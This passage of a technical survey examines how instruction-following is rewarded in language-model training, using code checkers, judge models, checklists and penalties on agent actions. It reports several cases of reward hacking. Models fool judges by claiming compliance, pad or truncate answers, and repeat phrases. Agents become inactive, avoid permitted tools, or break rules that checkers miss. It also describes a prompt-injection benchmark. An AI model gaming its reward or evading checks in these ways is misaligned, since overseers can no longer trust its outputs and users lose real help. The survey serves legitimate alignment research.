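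The comparison somewhat disadvantages the repaired model, which trained for 1,100 steps with 8 rollouts per prompt, while the standard set-up used 16 rollouts and around 2,000 steps. The score of 44.6 also counts answers like the keyword list as successes, so some of the lost gain was worthless to users. The benchmark scores don't show how much, because they don't measure what share of answers both met the constraints and answered the request well.

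### How far better checkers and second signals help

Defenders of adherence rewards can reply that these are engineering faults that developers can fix with stricter checkers or a better second score. The evidence supports this reply for loose checkers. In early experiments for *AdvancedIF* (2025), models learned to mislead the judge model by writing claims such as "all instructions are followed" in their answers. The researchers trained a more accurate judge and added two grading criteria aimed at such tricks, and they report that this fully solved the problem in their experiments.

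But a stricter checker would not have helped with the flower-shop question, because even a perfect program for checking its keyword and length constraints would accept the list. The reward also has to depend on whether the response fulfills the request.

Guo and colleagues added a judge model that checks whether an answer serves the user's intent, and rewarded only answers that passed this and the other checks. They measured hacking with trap instructions that invite known shortcuts, and kept the results out of the reward so that the model could not learn to avoid the traps. The intent check removed only about half of the hacking, lowering the rate from 14.5% to 7.6%. Their 32-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower on IFEval with the check (87.4%) than without it (90.0%).

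*Nemotron-Cascade* has the most encouraging results. NVIDIA's developers found that a verifier alone made answers worse by human-preference measures, so they added a preference score between 0 and 1 for answers that passed the verifier and gave all others 0. A high preference score therefore can't make up for a failed check, as it can in Pyatkin and colleagues' formula. Two reasoning models trained this way gained 18.2 and 14.8 points on IFBench and lost 3.6 and 2.9 on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark graded by a judge model. The report gives no scores for the same training without the preference score, so how much that score contributed is uncertain. The models had also just been trained on human preferences, and the preference model had 72 billion parameters, compared with 8 billion for Pyatkin and colleagues'.

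NVIDIA later dropped the second signal from this stage when training *Nemotron-Cascade 2*. It trained the model on constraints first, reached 83.1% on IFBench, and relied on later preference training to repair the answers. NVIDIA reports that the preference training hardly affected instruction-following scores. If that holds for other models, developers may not need to fit both goals into one reward.

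*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* proposes CALIF, which measures how likely the original model would have been to write the answer if the prompt had contained only the request. For example, "Config" is a very unlikely reply to a request for an explanation. The method needs no judge or preference model. Before training, the original model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without them, and their likelihoods set a range. An answer within the range that meets at least one constraint gets a bonus of 0.1. An answer below the range keeps its ordinary constraint reward, and one above it gets nothing.

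With CALIF, average quality ended at 4.59, slightly above where it started, and constraint satisfaction reached 34.6%. That keeps about 43% of the gain from ordinary constraint training. Penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point worked much worse. In the smallest model, a penalty strong enough to preserve quality raised constraint satisfaction by only 0.8 points.

The researchers found that CALIF needed its upper limit. When they rewarded the smallest model for likely answers without a limit, it learned to exploit this second signal by repeating predictable phrases. Its average answer grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, below the 2.16 it reached without the second signal.

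Another approach is to include the content of the request in the constraints. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) built document-drafting tasks that reward what each section must say as well as its format. Using Qwen2.5-7B, they compared training on these tasks with training on IF-RLVR's constraints. Under the IF-RLVR constraints, the median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps and 18 after 390, while the reward stayed at its maximum. The document tasks did not shorten answers in this way, but they added only 0.8 points on IFBench, compared with 16.0 from the IF-RLVR constraints. Much of that gap is probably due to the similarity between IF-RLVR's constraints and the benchmark's, so it is weak evidence that rewarding content makes constraints harder to learn.

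Even an accurate checker with content requirements can miss what makes an answer good. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, with a judge model grading each answer against a list of criteria. Three stronger judge models then reviewed the criteria that the training judge marked as newly met. On the medical questions, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% with a weak training judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one.

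But the strong judge did not make the answers better overall. Judges preferred the trained model when they graded with the list, but the original when they graded without it. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to make such lists harder to exploit by scoring each group of rollouts on a random part of the list, but this can't add a criterion missing from the list. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the lists too often rewarded answers for including something, which encourages a model to keep adding material. Anthropic's honesty reward may have had the same flaw, if it rewarded caveats and didn't penalize needless ones.

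## Rewarding constraints that a program cannot check

When no program can check whether an answer follows an instruction, a judge model has to assign the adherence reward, and any mistakes it makes become mistakes in the reward.

### Degrees of checkability

Some instructions take a few lines of code to check, and others are beyond any checker.

| Instruction | What a checker needs | What can go wrong |
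|---|---|---|
| "At most 100 words" | A word counter | Someone has to decide what counts as a word |
| "Do not use the web search tool" | The log of tool calls | The agent may fetch a page from the command line instead |
| "Keep a friendly tone" | A judge model that reads the answer | Reasonable readers disagree about borderline cases |
| "Keep the change minimal" | The edited code and an idea of the smallest edit that would work | Counting changed lines penalizes a large edit that was necessary |
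| "Do not do anything I would object to" | Knowledge of what the user wants, including wishes never expressed | The user may discover the objection only afterward |

Some instructions are hard to check because they are hard to state precisely. "Friendly" has no sharp definition, but a judge can read the whole answer, so a clearer definition or a better judge helps. Other instructions are clear, but compliance is hard to observe. A model told "Do not let the applicants' ages affect your ranking" may produce the same ranking whether or not it uses their ages, and then even a better judge could not tell from the ranking whether it had complied.

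Developers can sometimes make an instruction easier to check by narrowing it. "Keep the change minimal" could become "edit only the discount function", which a program can verify. But an agent could then rewrite that whole function for no reason and still pass.

### Code for some constraints, a judge for the rest

In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) call a constraint "hard" if simple rules can check it and "soft" if checking it requires an understanding of meaning. Only length, format and keyword constraints count as hard. Their method, VerIF, checks hard constraints with code and soft ones with a judge model.

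A pilot test supported this division. It measured how often different checkers, given a pair of answers, picked the one that followed the instruction better. When the worse answer broke only hard constraints, code picked correctly in 60.6% of pairs and the judge model QwQ-32B in 31.5%. When it broke only soft constraints, code picked correctly in 13.2% and QwQ-32B in 48.1%. Ties probably counted as failures, because some of these scores are far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

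The training data, VerInstruct, took four steps to build:

1. Take about 25,000 requests with existing answers from four public datasets.
2. Have a language model write down constraints that the existing answer already meets, such as its style. A script adds length limits based on the answer's actual length. This mostly avoids impossible combinations, since at least one answer meets them all.
3. Have another model write a short Python checker for each hard constraint, and label each soft constraint for the judge. The researchers reviewed the Python code and found almost no errors.
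4. Drop instructions with fewer than two constraints.

The result is about 22,000 instructions with 6.2 constraints each on average, of which 77.7% are soft. The reward is:

reward = (H + S) ÷ 2

H is 1 if the answer meets every hard constraint, and S is 1 if the judge finds that it meets every soft one. The reward for a rollout can therefore only be 0, 0.5 or 1. An average instruction has about 1.4 hard constraints and 4.8 soft ones, so missing a word limit can lower the reward as much as ignoring every request about style and content.

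Peng and colleagues trained two models with GRPO, using 16 rollouts per prompt. The first, Tülu 3's fine-tuned model before any preference training, rose from 68.4% to 84.5% on strict IFEval. The finished Tülu 3 scored 79.7%, but it matched or slightly beat the newly trained model on two benchmarks with many soft constraints. The second, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, rose from 59.9% to 75.6% on IFEval but only from 66% to 68% on CFBench, which covers a wide range of constraint types. Some of the gains were on kinds of constraints absent from the training data, and a later section discusses these gains.

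To find out what each half contributed, the researchers retrained the first model with parts of the checker removed or replaced. Multi-IF scores are for the third turn of a conversation.

| Checker during training | IFEval | Multi-IF | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Code for hard, QwQ-32B for soft (VerIF) | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| QwQ-32B for all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
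| QwQ-32B for soft, hard unscored | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Code for hard, soft unscored | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
| Code for hard, Qwen2.5-72B for soft | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71.0 |

Removing the judge lowered scores the most. With code alone, the CFBench score fell four points below its level before training. Even on IFEval, where programs check everything, code alone did worse than the judge alone. Peng and colleagues suggest that the code had little to score because most of the constraints in their dataset, VerInstruct, are soft. If so, the result reflects the dataset more than the value of code checks, since IF-RLVR achieved high IFEval scores with code alone and many more checkable constraints.

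Removing the code mattered less. The paper says that dropping any part makes the model worse, but the model does one point better on CFBench when hard constraints aren't scored. The last row shows that a larger judge isn't necessarily better. Qwen2.5-72B has more than twice as many parameters as QwQ-32B, but it doesn't reason at length before answering and had to assess all the soft constraints at once.

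Running the judge also takes a lot of compute. QwQ-32B used eight high-end processors and still took up about 80% of the time in each training step. The researchers therefore trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on 130,000 of QwQ-32B's verdicts. The smaller judge needed one processor, and the model trained with it scored 80.0% on IFEval. They call this competitive, though it is 4.5 points lower than with the original judge.

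### Turning an instruction into a checklist

VerIF gives no credit for meeting only four of five soft constraints. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) score each requirement separately in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They turn each instruction into a list of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the generated text in Spanish?"

The simplest way to get such a list is to ask a model to extract it from the instruction. The researchers got better lists by first collecting answers of varying quality from four small models, then asking a 72-billion-parameter model to list the ways an answer could fail. That model also gave each item an importance weight from 0 to 100.

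The judge scores each item 25 times on a scale from 0 to 100, and these scores are averaged to reduce noise. If a program can check the item exactly, its score of 0 or 100 is averaged with the judge's. The total is the weighted average over all items. Suppose a user asks for a sentence with the word "dense". Containing the word has weight 100, and being a coherent sentence has weight 75. If the judge's average scores are 90 and 80 and the program finds the word, the first item scores 95 and the total is (100 × 95 + 75 × 80) ÷ 175, or about 89.

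In early versions, models hacked the reward by writing an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers then added one item to every list to check whether the response addresses the request directly and in a suitable tone.

The method trains with DPO, although the paper calls it reinforcement learning. The model writes two answers to each of 130,000 real user requests, and the checklist determines which is better. Training uses only the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one checklist item. The table compares this with DPO on pairs ranked by one of two ordinary reward models, Skywork or ArmoRM, or by the same judge without a checklist. All versions start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. An answer counts as correct on FollowBench only if it meets every constraint, and the last two columns measure general chat quality.

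| Source of the ranking | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 75.0 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork | 75.8 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 73.8 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Judge without a checklist | 73.0 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Judge and code with a checklist | 77.3 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

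The title overstates the result, since Skywork did better on both chat benchmarks, but only the checklist improved all five scores. The comparison with the plain judge is the most informative because the same model did the grading in both cases. The checklist version scored 3.6 to 8.0 points higher on every measure. An example of translation into Spanish suggests why. The plain judge gave 100 to both a correct translation and a jumble of several languages, while the judge with the checklist gave them 95.2 and 0. The program also gave both 100, so automatically written code can be a poor checker too.

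Others pay experts to write the lists, often called rubrics. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 training prompts with 10 to 40 criteria each. The researchers work for Surge AI, which sells such data. The experts first restate what the user wants, because criteria based on the literal request can reward an unhelpful response. If someone summarizes a Spanish economics article fluently and asks for help improving their Spanish, a list of beginner vocabulary technically answers the request but is too basic to help them.

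The researchers also test each criterion on the judge. They grade an answer by hand, check that the judge agrees, then edit the answer so that the correct verdict changes and check that the judge's verdict changes too. This exposed a criterion against alliteration that led the judge to reject the phrase "his heart". Training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 900 of the prompts, with the share of criteria met as the reward, raised that share from 57.9% to 73.4% on unseen prompts. This was a single run, graded by a judge model.

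Such training can be cheap, but scores don't keep rising indefinitely. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) spent about $12 on judging for a run that used expert criteria from *AdvancedIF*. The average score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined. Style, phrasing and format improved most, while some criteria about content and facts remained unmet.

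### Training a judge without a stronger model

QwQ-32B and the 72-billion-parameter judge are both much larger than the models they helped train. A developer at the frontier has no larger model to use. In *Beyond the Trade-off*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) avoid the need for one by deriving the judge's training labels from how they write the prompts.

One method starts with a simple request and adds constraints one at a time, up to five. Suppose the first prompt is "Describe a beach" and the second adds "in the voice of a pirate". The model answers both, and its second answer is used as an example of meeting the pirate constraint and its first as an example of failing it. No person or stronger model has to label anything. The researchers train a small classifier on these examples and use its estimated probability of compliance as the reward for soft constraints, which a program cannot check.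 Programs check the hard constraints, and the final reward is the average over all constraints.

The labels are wrong when the model fails to follow a constraint it was given, or happens to meet one it wasn't given. Such errors seem rare in this data, where the labels had a rank correlation of 0.94 with human annotations. The classifier was less accurate. On 50 groups of answers ranked by people, its rankings had a correlation of 0.61 with the human ones, compared with 0.73 for QwQ-32B, but it took 0.3 seconds per group, compared with 35.7 for QwQ-32B.

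With this reward, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model rose from 61.7% to 71.7% on IFEval, and its average on six reasoning and knowledge benchmarks stayed at 52.0%. The training included math and science questions to protect those abilities. VerIF raised the same starting model's score by 14.4 points on the same IFEval measure. A stronger judge may therefore be worth the resources it requires, although the two projects also used different data.

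### How accurate the judges are

Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how well judge models assess individual constraints. In one, *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), people checked 6,011 answers to 842 instructions. The paper reports an F1 score for spotting violations, which is high only if the judge catches most real violations and raises few false alarms.

| Judge | F1 on violated constraints | F1 on followed constraints |
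|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.744 | 0.923 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.681 | 0.909 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.610 | 0.887 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.496 | 0.882 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.455 | 0.865 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.251 | 0.840 |

The scores in the right-hand column are less reassuring than they look, because people marked 74.6% of the constraints as followed, so a judge that approved everything would score about 0.85. The two judges at the bottom, which VerIF and the checklist method used, score close to that. They were still useful in training, probably because a reward only has to favor better answers on average. VerIF's results also improved with the judge that was better at spotting violations.

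Judges did better on numbers and format than on style or on constraints that depend on a social situation. They did worse when an instruction had many constraints, and when stronger models had written the answers. A judge that is good enough for early training may therefore become inadequate as models improve.

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as judges on 3,486 items chosen because other judges had disagreed about them, so the results overstate ordinary error rates. On the harder items, GPT-4o scored 56.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. OpenAI's o3 scored 84.8%, but it had also helped produce the reference labels.

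Judges should assess the items in a list one at a time. With reasoning enabled, GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% when it judged each item separately and 70.4% when it judged the whole list at once. VerIF uses the whole-list approach, which takes less compute.

Developers can also train better judges. Training on human verdicts raised the *AdvancedIF* judge's F1 score for agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attached a simple classifier to the internal activations of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The classifier matched GPT-4o's verdicts 87.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% when the same model wrote its verdicts as text. People agreed with GPT-4o on 90.9% of a sample, and most disagreements were about soft qualities such as clarity, so a judge that matches GPT-4o can still be wrong.

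### What judge errors do to the reward

A judge's small error rate adds up over a long list of constraints. Suppose an instruction has ten constraints, and the judge assesses each one correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others. An answer that meets all ten passes every check with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Under an all-or-nothing reward, that answer therefore gets no reward about 40% of the time.

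An answer that breaks one of the ten items rarely benefits from the judge's errors, because the judge has to miss the violation and also pass the other nine items. This happens about 3% of the time. The table compares a fully compliant answer with one that breaks one item. Partial credit is the share of items passed.

| | All-or-nothing | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward, compliant answer | 0.60 | 0.95 |
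| Average reward, answer with one violation | 0.03 | 0.86 |
| Compliant answer scores higher | 58% | 70% |
| The two tie | 41% | 23% |
| Answer with one violation scores higher | 1% | 7% |

Partial credit ranks the two answers correctly more often than the all-or-nothing reward does, but it also reverses them more often. The all-or-nothing reward mostly fails by giving both answers 0, which is harmless in a pair but can be harmful in a large group. If one of 16 rollouts is compliant and the other 15 each break one item, there is about a 15% chance that the compliant rollout gets 0 while at least one of the others gets 1. The update then lowers the probability of the only answer that followed every instruction.

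In the *AdvancedIF* experiments, the all-or-nothing reward raised the share of answers meeting every criterion from 51.4% to 58.1%, while partial credit raised it to 53.6%. The researchers suspect that errors on individual criteria made partial credit noisier. The benchmark also counts only full compliance, which is what the all-or-nothing reward trains. *AdvancedIF* reports 55.7% for an equal mix of the two rewards, but the three category scores it gives for that mix average 52.8%.

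Longer lists make partial credit more attractive. With 19 items, the median in ComplexConstraints, even a perfect answer would pass every item only 38% of the time. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) keeps partial credit but, instead of adding up points, estimates the answer's overall quality from the pattern of passes and failures, using a statistical model like those for scoring exams. Across four sets of criteria, this method scored 1.7 points higher than ordinary GRPO.

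It is optimistic to assume that a judge is equally accurate on met and broken items. Suppose it passes 98% of met items but catches only 60% of violations. If answers meet 92% of items, its overall accuracy is still 95%. On a ten-item checklist, a fully compliant answer then passes every item 82% of the time, while an answer with one violation does so 33% of the time. That second figure would be only 3% if the judge were 95% accurate on both met and broken items. Developers therefore need to know how often a judge misses violations, not just its overall accuracy.

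Missed violations matter most when breaking the instruction makes the task easier. In the earlier example, an agent succeeded 30% of the time when it complied and 80% when it violated the instruction. If the task reward were gated on this judge's verdict, complying would earn 0.29 on average and violating would earn 0.32. Training would therefore push the agent toward violating the instruction, even though the judge is right 95% of the time.

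The judge's errors are often not independent either. If it misreads a criterion, as with "his heart", it may fail every rollout on that criterion. An all-or-nothing reward then gives no training signal for that prompt, but partial credit can still provide one through the other criteria.

### Violations that leave no trace

All these methods score what the checker can read in the transcript, the record of the model's text and tool calls, so they can't score an instruction when breaking it leaves the transcript unchanged. A user might ask a model to ignore the applicants' ages, to read a pasted contract to the end before summarizing it, or to solve a puzzle without relying on a remembered solution. In each case, a model that disobeys can produce the same text as one that complies. A judge can look for signs of a violation, but rewarding their absence would also reward a model for hiding them.

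Developers can sometimes create the missing evidence. To test the instruction about age, they could rerun the same applications with different ages and see whether the ranking changes. This shows whether age affects the model's rankings in general, but not whether it affected any particular one. Someone also has to think of the test beforehand, which isn't possible for objections the user has never expressed.

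More complete records also help. An agent that opens a forbidden file may give the same final answer as one that doesn't, but the log of its actions will show that it opened the file.

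## Penalizing broken instructions in agent training

Developers can use an action log to penalize an agent at the step where it breaks an instruction. That may be only one step in a task of fifty, but the damage it causes may be permanent.

The byte-by-byte check on the online shop's test files works because an edit stays in the files, but an agent can break other instructions without leaving a trace in the final code. If the user also writes, "Ask me before you email any customers," and the agent sends an email without asking, the repaired code is the same as if it had asked, the tests pass, and nobody can take the email back. Similarly, an agent that switches off the shop's payment checks while debugging and then switches them back on leaves the same final state as one that never touched them.

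A checker for a rule such as "get the user's agreement before sending an email" has to examine each action together with what came before it, because sending the email is a violation only if the user has not yet agreed.

Penalizing the whole rollout also doesn't separate the email from the forty-nine sensible actions, so basic GRPO would make them all less likely. This error averages out over many rollouts, because the sensible actions also appear in rollouts without the email, but rollouts of long tasks take a lot of compute.

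### A penalty on the offending action

Li and Shi, who work at Pine AI and the University of Washington, designed RLVP for agents that phone banks and other businesses on a user's behalf. They argue that a program can often recognize a bad move but can seldom tell whether an agent is getting closer to its goal, so developers should use programs mainly to penalize bad moves. Their rule engine examines every action:

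```
function path_signal(state_before_action, action):
    if action breaks a rule in this state:
        return -penalty
    if action meets an obligation that is still open:
        return +credit
    return 0
```

If a bank requires authentication before a transaction, the agent gets the penalty for attempting the transaction first and the credit for authenticating. The training code attaches each penalty or credit to the tokens of the action that caused it. The rollout also gets an ordinary task reward at the end. The code normalizes this reward separately from the penalties and credits, then adds the two.

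Suppose a successful rollout has a task advantage of +1, and the normalized penalty for the unapproved email is −2. The tokens that sent the email then get an advantage of −1, while the rest of the rollout keeps +1. The update makes the email less likely and the bug fix more likely.

In an experiment with chains of file operations, Li and Shi compared this with adding the same signals to the rollout's total reward. The agent then needed twice as many episodes to reach the success threshold. (An episode is another word for a rollout.)

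The full recipe also starts training with a few scripted demonstrations of compliant behavior and fades out the path signal once the agent complies reliably. In the file experiment, leaving the signal on pushed the agent toward longer episodes with more checking than the task needed.

### Fewer violations, but few successes

Li and Shi first tested RLVP on simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks. The rules included checking a precondition before acting, reading a file before changing it, and not repeating a request that had just been refused. Agents trained on the task reward alone solved new tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode. With RLVP, success stayed high and violations fell to almost none in models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

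They then used TerminalBench, a benchmark in which agents run real shell commands inside a container. The penalty applied to destructive commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents or dropping a database. The table shows averages over five training runs with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| | Task reward only | RLVP |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks solved | 0.122 | 0.097 |
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
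| Productive actions per episode | About 4 | About 13 |

The difference in success is well within the variation between runs, but the drop in violations far exceeds it. The agent did not achieve this drop by doing less. It committed about one violation for every 20 productive actions, compared with almost one for every productive action under the task reward alone.

But both agents failed about nine tasks in ten. In groups where every rollout failed, the penalty alone determined the update, so the task reward did little to counteract it. Li and Shi acknowledge that they have not yet tested a more capable model.

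The same effect is clearer in a second experiment, in which an 8-billion-parameter agent was trained to fix software bugs that were far too hard for it. With the task reward alone, the agent took about 1.5 productive actions per episode throughout training. With added credits for running tests and making edits, and penalties for habits such as repeating a failed command, it ended at 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another. Part of that rise is unsurprising because the credits rewarded those actions, but the penalized habits also declined. Both agents solved essentially none of the bugs.

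RLVP's rules are also designed to be outcome-neutral. This fits awkwardly with the paper's motivation for the method, that breaking rules often raises apparent success. For example, an agent that skips a bank's authentication steps may resolve a dispute sooner, in which case following the rule would lower its apparent success.

The experiments did not test that case. Testing it would require a capable agent that often succeeds by breaking the rule and succeeds much less often when it complies. The earlier arithmetic suggests that a large enough penalty could still work, but the sixfold drop in violations is weak evidence that it would, because it came from agents that rarely succeed.

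### The inaction trap

The risk that a penalty teaches an agent to do nothing is greatest early in training, when successes are rare and accidental violations are common. Suppose an attempt succeeds 5% of the time and breaks a rule by accident 30% of the time. With a task reward of 1 and a penalty of 1, the average reward for an attempt is:

0.05 − 0.30 = −0.25

Doing nothing earns 0, so the agent would do better to stop trying. In this example, that is true for any penalty above about 0.17 (0.05 ÷ 0.30).

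An agent can fall into the trap gradually. If the 30% risk is spread evenly over 20 actions, each action has about a 1.8% chance of breaking the rule. An agent that quits after five actions then breaks it only about 8.5% of the time. Even if it never succeeds, it averages −0.085, which is better than −0.25, so training favors quitting earlier and earlier.

A smaller penalty may not help if the agent can also break the rule on purpose. Suppose doing so succeeds 40% of the time, and the checker catches every violation. Honest attempts beat deliberate violations only if the penalty exceeds (0.40 − 0.05) ÷ (1 − 0.30), which is 0.5. But they beat doing nothing only if the penalty is below 0.17, so no penalty makes honest attempts the best option.

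Practice widens the range of penalties that make honest work the best strategy. If honest success rises to 30% and accidental violations fall to 5%, the range runs from about 0.11 to 6. This is a reason to teach the task, or start with demonstrations, before applying a large penalty.

In a theorem-proving experiment with a 30-billion-parameter model, Li and Shi penalized every proof step that caused an error and gave no task reward. Success fell to essentially zero in all three runs, because a model can avoid the penalty by attempting nothing. When they added a credit for progress, two runs still collapsed and the third reached full success. None of the runs without a penalty collapsed.

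They saw the same collapse in simulated airline customer service, where success depends on subtle questions such as who qualifies for a refund. General rules about the order of actions led the agent to stop making risky tool calls within a few training iterations. Rules based on the airline's policy avoided the collapse, but the agent did no better on average than with the task reward alone.

### Four design rules

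From these experiments, Li and Shi derive four rules for penalties:

1. Penalize a specific bad action, never a lack of progress. An agent can avoid every "unproductive step" by taking no steps.
2. Keep the task reward as the main reason to act. A penalty should only change how the agent does the task.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant action. Without the credit, agents learned compliance more slowly and less consistently.
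4. Make sure the agent can find the compliant action and cannot fool the checker.

The fourth rule is based on two further experiments. In one, an agent could write to a protected file only after reading an access file and requesting permission. Otherwise, the write returned a success message but did nothing. The untrained model never read the access file, even with the rule in its prompt, so training had no compliant rollout to reinforce. Every method that used only rewards ended with no successes. A single demonstration was enough for the agent to succeed on every new task.

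In the other experiment, a 1.7-billion-parameter model judged its own actions. It flagged every violation, and 94% of its flags were correct. Yet after training on these judgments, the model averaged 0.94 violations per episode and completed no tasks, compared with 0.38 violations and a success rate of 0.33 when a program applied the same rules. Li and Shi attribute the difference to the false flags. Their result is discouraging for using judge models to assign penalties, although the judge was very small. The experiment also doesn't show that penalties from the program worked reliably. The 0.33 success rate has a standard deviation of 0.47 over three runs, which is what one complete success and two complete failures would produce.

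### Learning from a policy gate

Some companies already run a policy gate, a program that inspects each of an agent's tool calls and blocks those that a written policy forbids. Unlike a gated reward, the gate stops the action itself. In Policy-Verified Self-Training, Yu reuses the gate's verdicts to train the agent.

Yu used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants instructions in tool outputs, and wrote a one-page policy each for banking, travel and office work. One banking rule allows a payment only if the user has named the recipient or the recipient appears in the account's records. The gate keeps the user's words separate from text that tools return, so an attacker cannot approve a payment by adding a name to an invoice.

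Yu doesn't train directly on the combined reward described earlier. The method uses only whether a rollout succeeded and whether it contained any violation:

1. The agent, Qwen3-8B, attempts each training task four times, with and without an attack, for 2,351 rollouts in all.
2. The gate replays every rollout and checks each tool call using only the facts available at that point.
3. Supervised fine-tuning uses 158 rollouts that succeeded without a violation.
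4. DPO then uses 113 pairs of rollouts on the same task. The preferred rollout succeeded without a violation. The other contains a violation, and Yu cuts it off right after the turn with the first forbidden call.

The table shows results, in percent, on new tasks under attack with the gate switched off. All the DPO versions start from the model in the third row.

| Training | Tasks completed | Successful attacks | Rollouts with a violation |
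|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5 | 12.4 | 37.2 |
| Fine-tuning on all successes | 35.4 | 5.4 | 30.8 |
| Fine-tuning on successes without violations | 40.2 | 5.5 | 28.8 |
| DPO against violations | 39.9 | 0.5 | 10.3 |
| DPO against any failure | 45.1 | 1.2 | 20.2 |
| DPO against failures without violations | 41.0 | 6.5 | 31.9 |
| DPO against successful attacks | 40.2 | 0.4 | 22.0 |

Filtering out violations before fine-tuning made little difference, because 499 of the 570 successful training rollouts had none. Most of the improvement came from showing the model violations as examples to avoid. DPO against failures without violations did not help, so preference training alone cannot explain the result. But the task completion rate was 5.2 percentage points lower with DPO against violations than with DPO against any failure.

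The gate also intervened less often after training, in 8.8% of rollouts, down from 39.2%. Some of the improvement extended to office work even when the agent was trained only on banking and travel. That agent violated the office-work policy in 16.7% of rollouts, compared with 34.8% for the original model, mostly because it was less likely to misuse tools shared across the areas.

Part of the gain comes from the agent avoiding tools even when it is allowed to use them. In banking, the training data contained no compliant rollout with a legitimate use of the payment tool, and permitted payments fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 rollouts after training. In travel, the agent stopped creating calendar events, and its success on tasks that required a change to the data fell from 64.3% to zero. The training data included 25 legitimate uses of the calendar tool, so having both permitted and forbidden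 examples wasn't enough to prevent this. Yu tried limiting the number of negative examples for each tool, which raised overall success but did not help in travel.

However, the agent had learned to do more than avoid tools. Yu compared 41 situations where a tool call was forbidden with near-identical ones where it was permitted. The original model made 56.1% of the forbidden calls and 19.5% of the permitted ones. The trained model made none of the forbidden calls and 24.4% of the permitted ones. It distinguished forbidden calls from permitted ones for payments and emails, but it made no hotel bookings or calendar entries, even when they were permitted.

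In a separate airline experiment, the agent completed 40.0% of tasks before DPO, and 46.8% of its calls that changed data broke the policy. After DPO, it made no calls that changed data in 60 simulated conversations, so its violation rate fell to zero. It still completed 31.7% of tasks, presumably those that required no change. A developer who looked only at the success and violation rates, and not at the number of calls that changed data, might have mistaken this for a modest trade-off.

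The gate also wrongly flagged some rollouts. Of the 71 successful training rollouts that it marked as violating, 26 contained only a change the user had requested. To find such errors, Yu recommends replaying the original model's rollouts through the gate before training.

In the other 45, the agent carried out an action planted by the attacker. Such an action normally does nothing for the user's task, so the user loses little when the agent refuses it. Policy-Verified Self-Training is good evidence that an agent can learn a security policy from its own violations, but like RLVP, it hardly tests rules that make the user's task harder.

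### Format rules and user instructions

Many recipes for training agents penalize malformed tool calls, and this penalty can look like a reward for following instructions. *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent World Model, a set of 1,000 synthetic applications for training agents to use tools. A tool call in the wrong format ends the rollout at once with a reward of −1. Otherwise, the agent gets 1 for completing the task, 0.1 for completing part of it and 0 for anything else.

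This penalty for malformed tool calls differs from one for breaking a user's instruction. The format rule helps the agent succeed, because a tool cannot run a malformed call. The rule is also the same in every episode, so the agent can learn it as a fixed habit. An instruction such as "do not use the web search tool" appears only in some prompts, so the agent has to notice whether the current prompt contains it.

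To tell whether a reward teaches instruction-following or a fixed rule, one can delete the instruction from the prompt and see whether the reward for the same rollout changes. It doesn't change for Agent World Model's format rule. By this test, RLVP's rule engine also teaches mostly fixed rules, since the designers choose them for a whole domain. Yu's gate comes closer to rewarding instruction-following because it permits or forbids the same payment depending on what the user has written.

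Format penalties can work against a user's wishes. Wang and colleagues found that their 8-billion-parameter agent got worse at recognizing when not to call a tool, and its score on that part of a benchmark fell from 76.4 to 70.8. They suggest that the format reward caused the drop, because it always encouraged tool calls and penalized refusals. The scores of the smaller and larger agents barely changed, so the effect may depend on the model.

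### Teaching constraints by example

Developers can also teach agents to follow instructions before reinforcement learning starts. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training two coding agents this way. Poolside's developers added synthetic requirements to the system messages of coding tasks, such as which tools to use and how to format the output. A teacher model then produced solutions that met these requirements, and supervised fine-tuning trained the agents to imitate them. The developers report improving both the share of tasks solved and adherence to the requirements, which a judge model measured by splitting each system message into separate requirements and scoring them one by one.

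These examples were added for two reasons. Without them, reinforcement learning tended to make the model forget such constraints. Over half of the agent tasks also earned no reward because the model broke a system-message constraint before its code was evaluated.

The reward for the later reinforcement learning has no separate term for following instructions:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The tests pass, or the final answer is correct | 1 |
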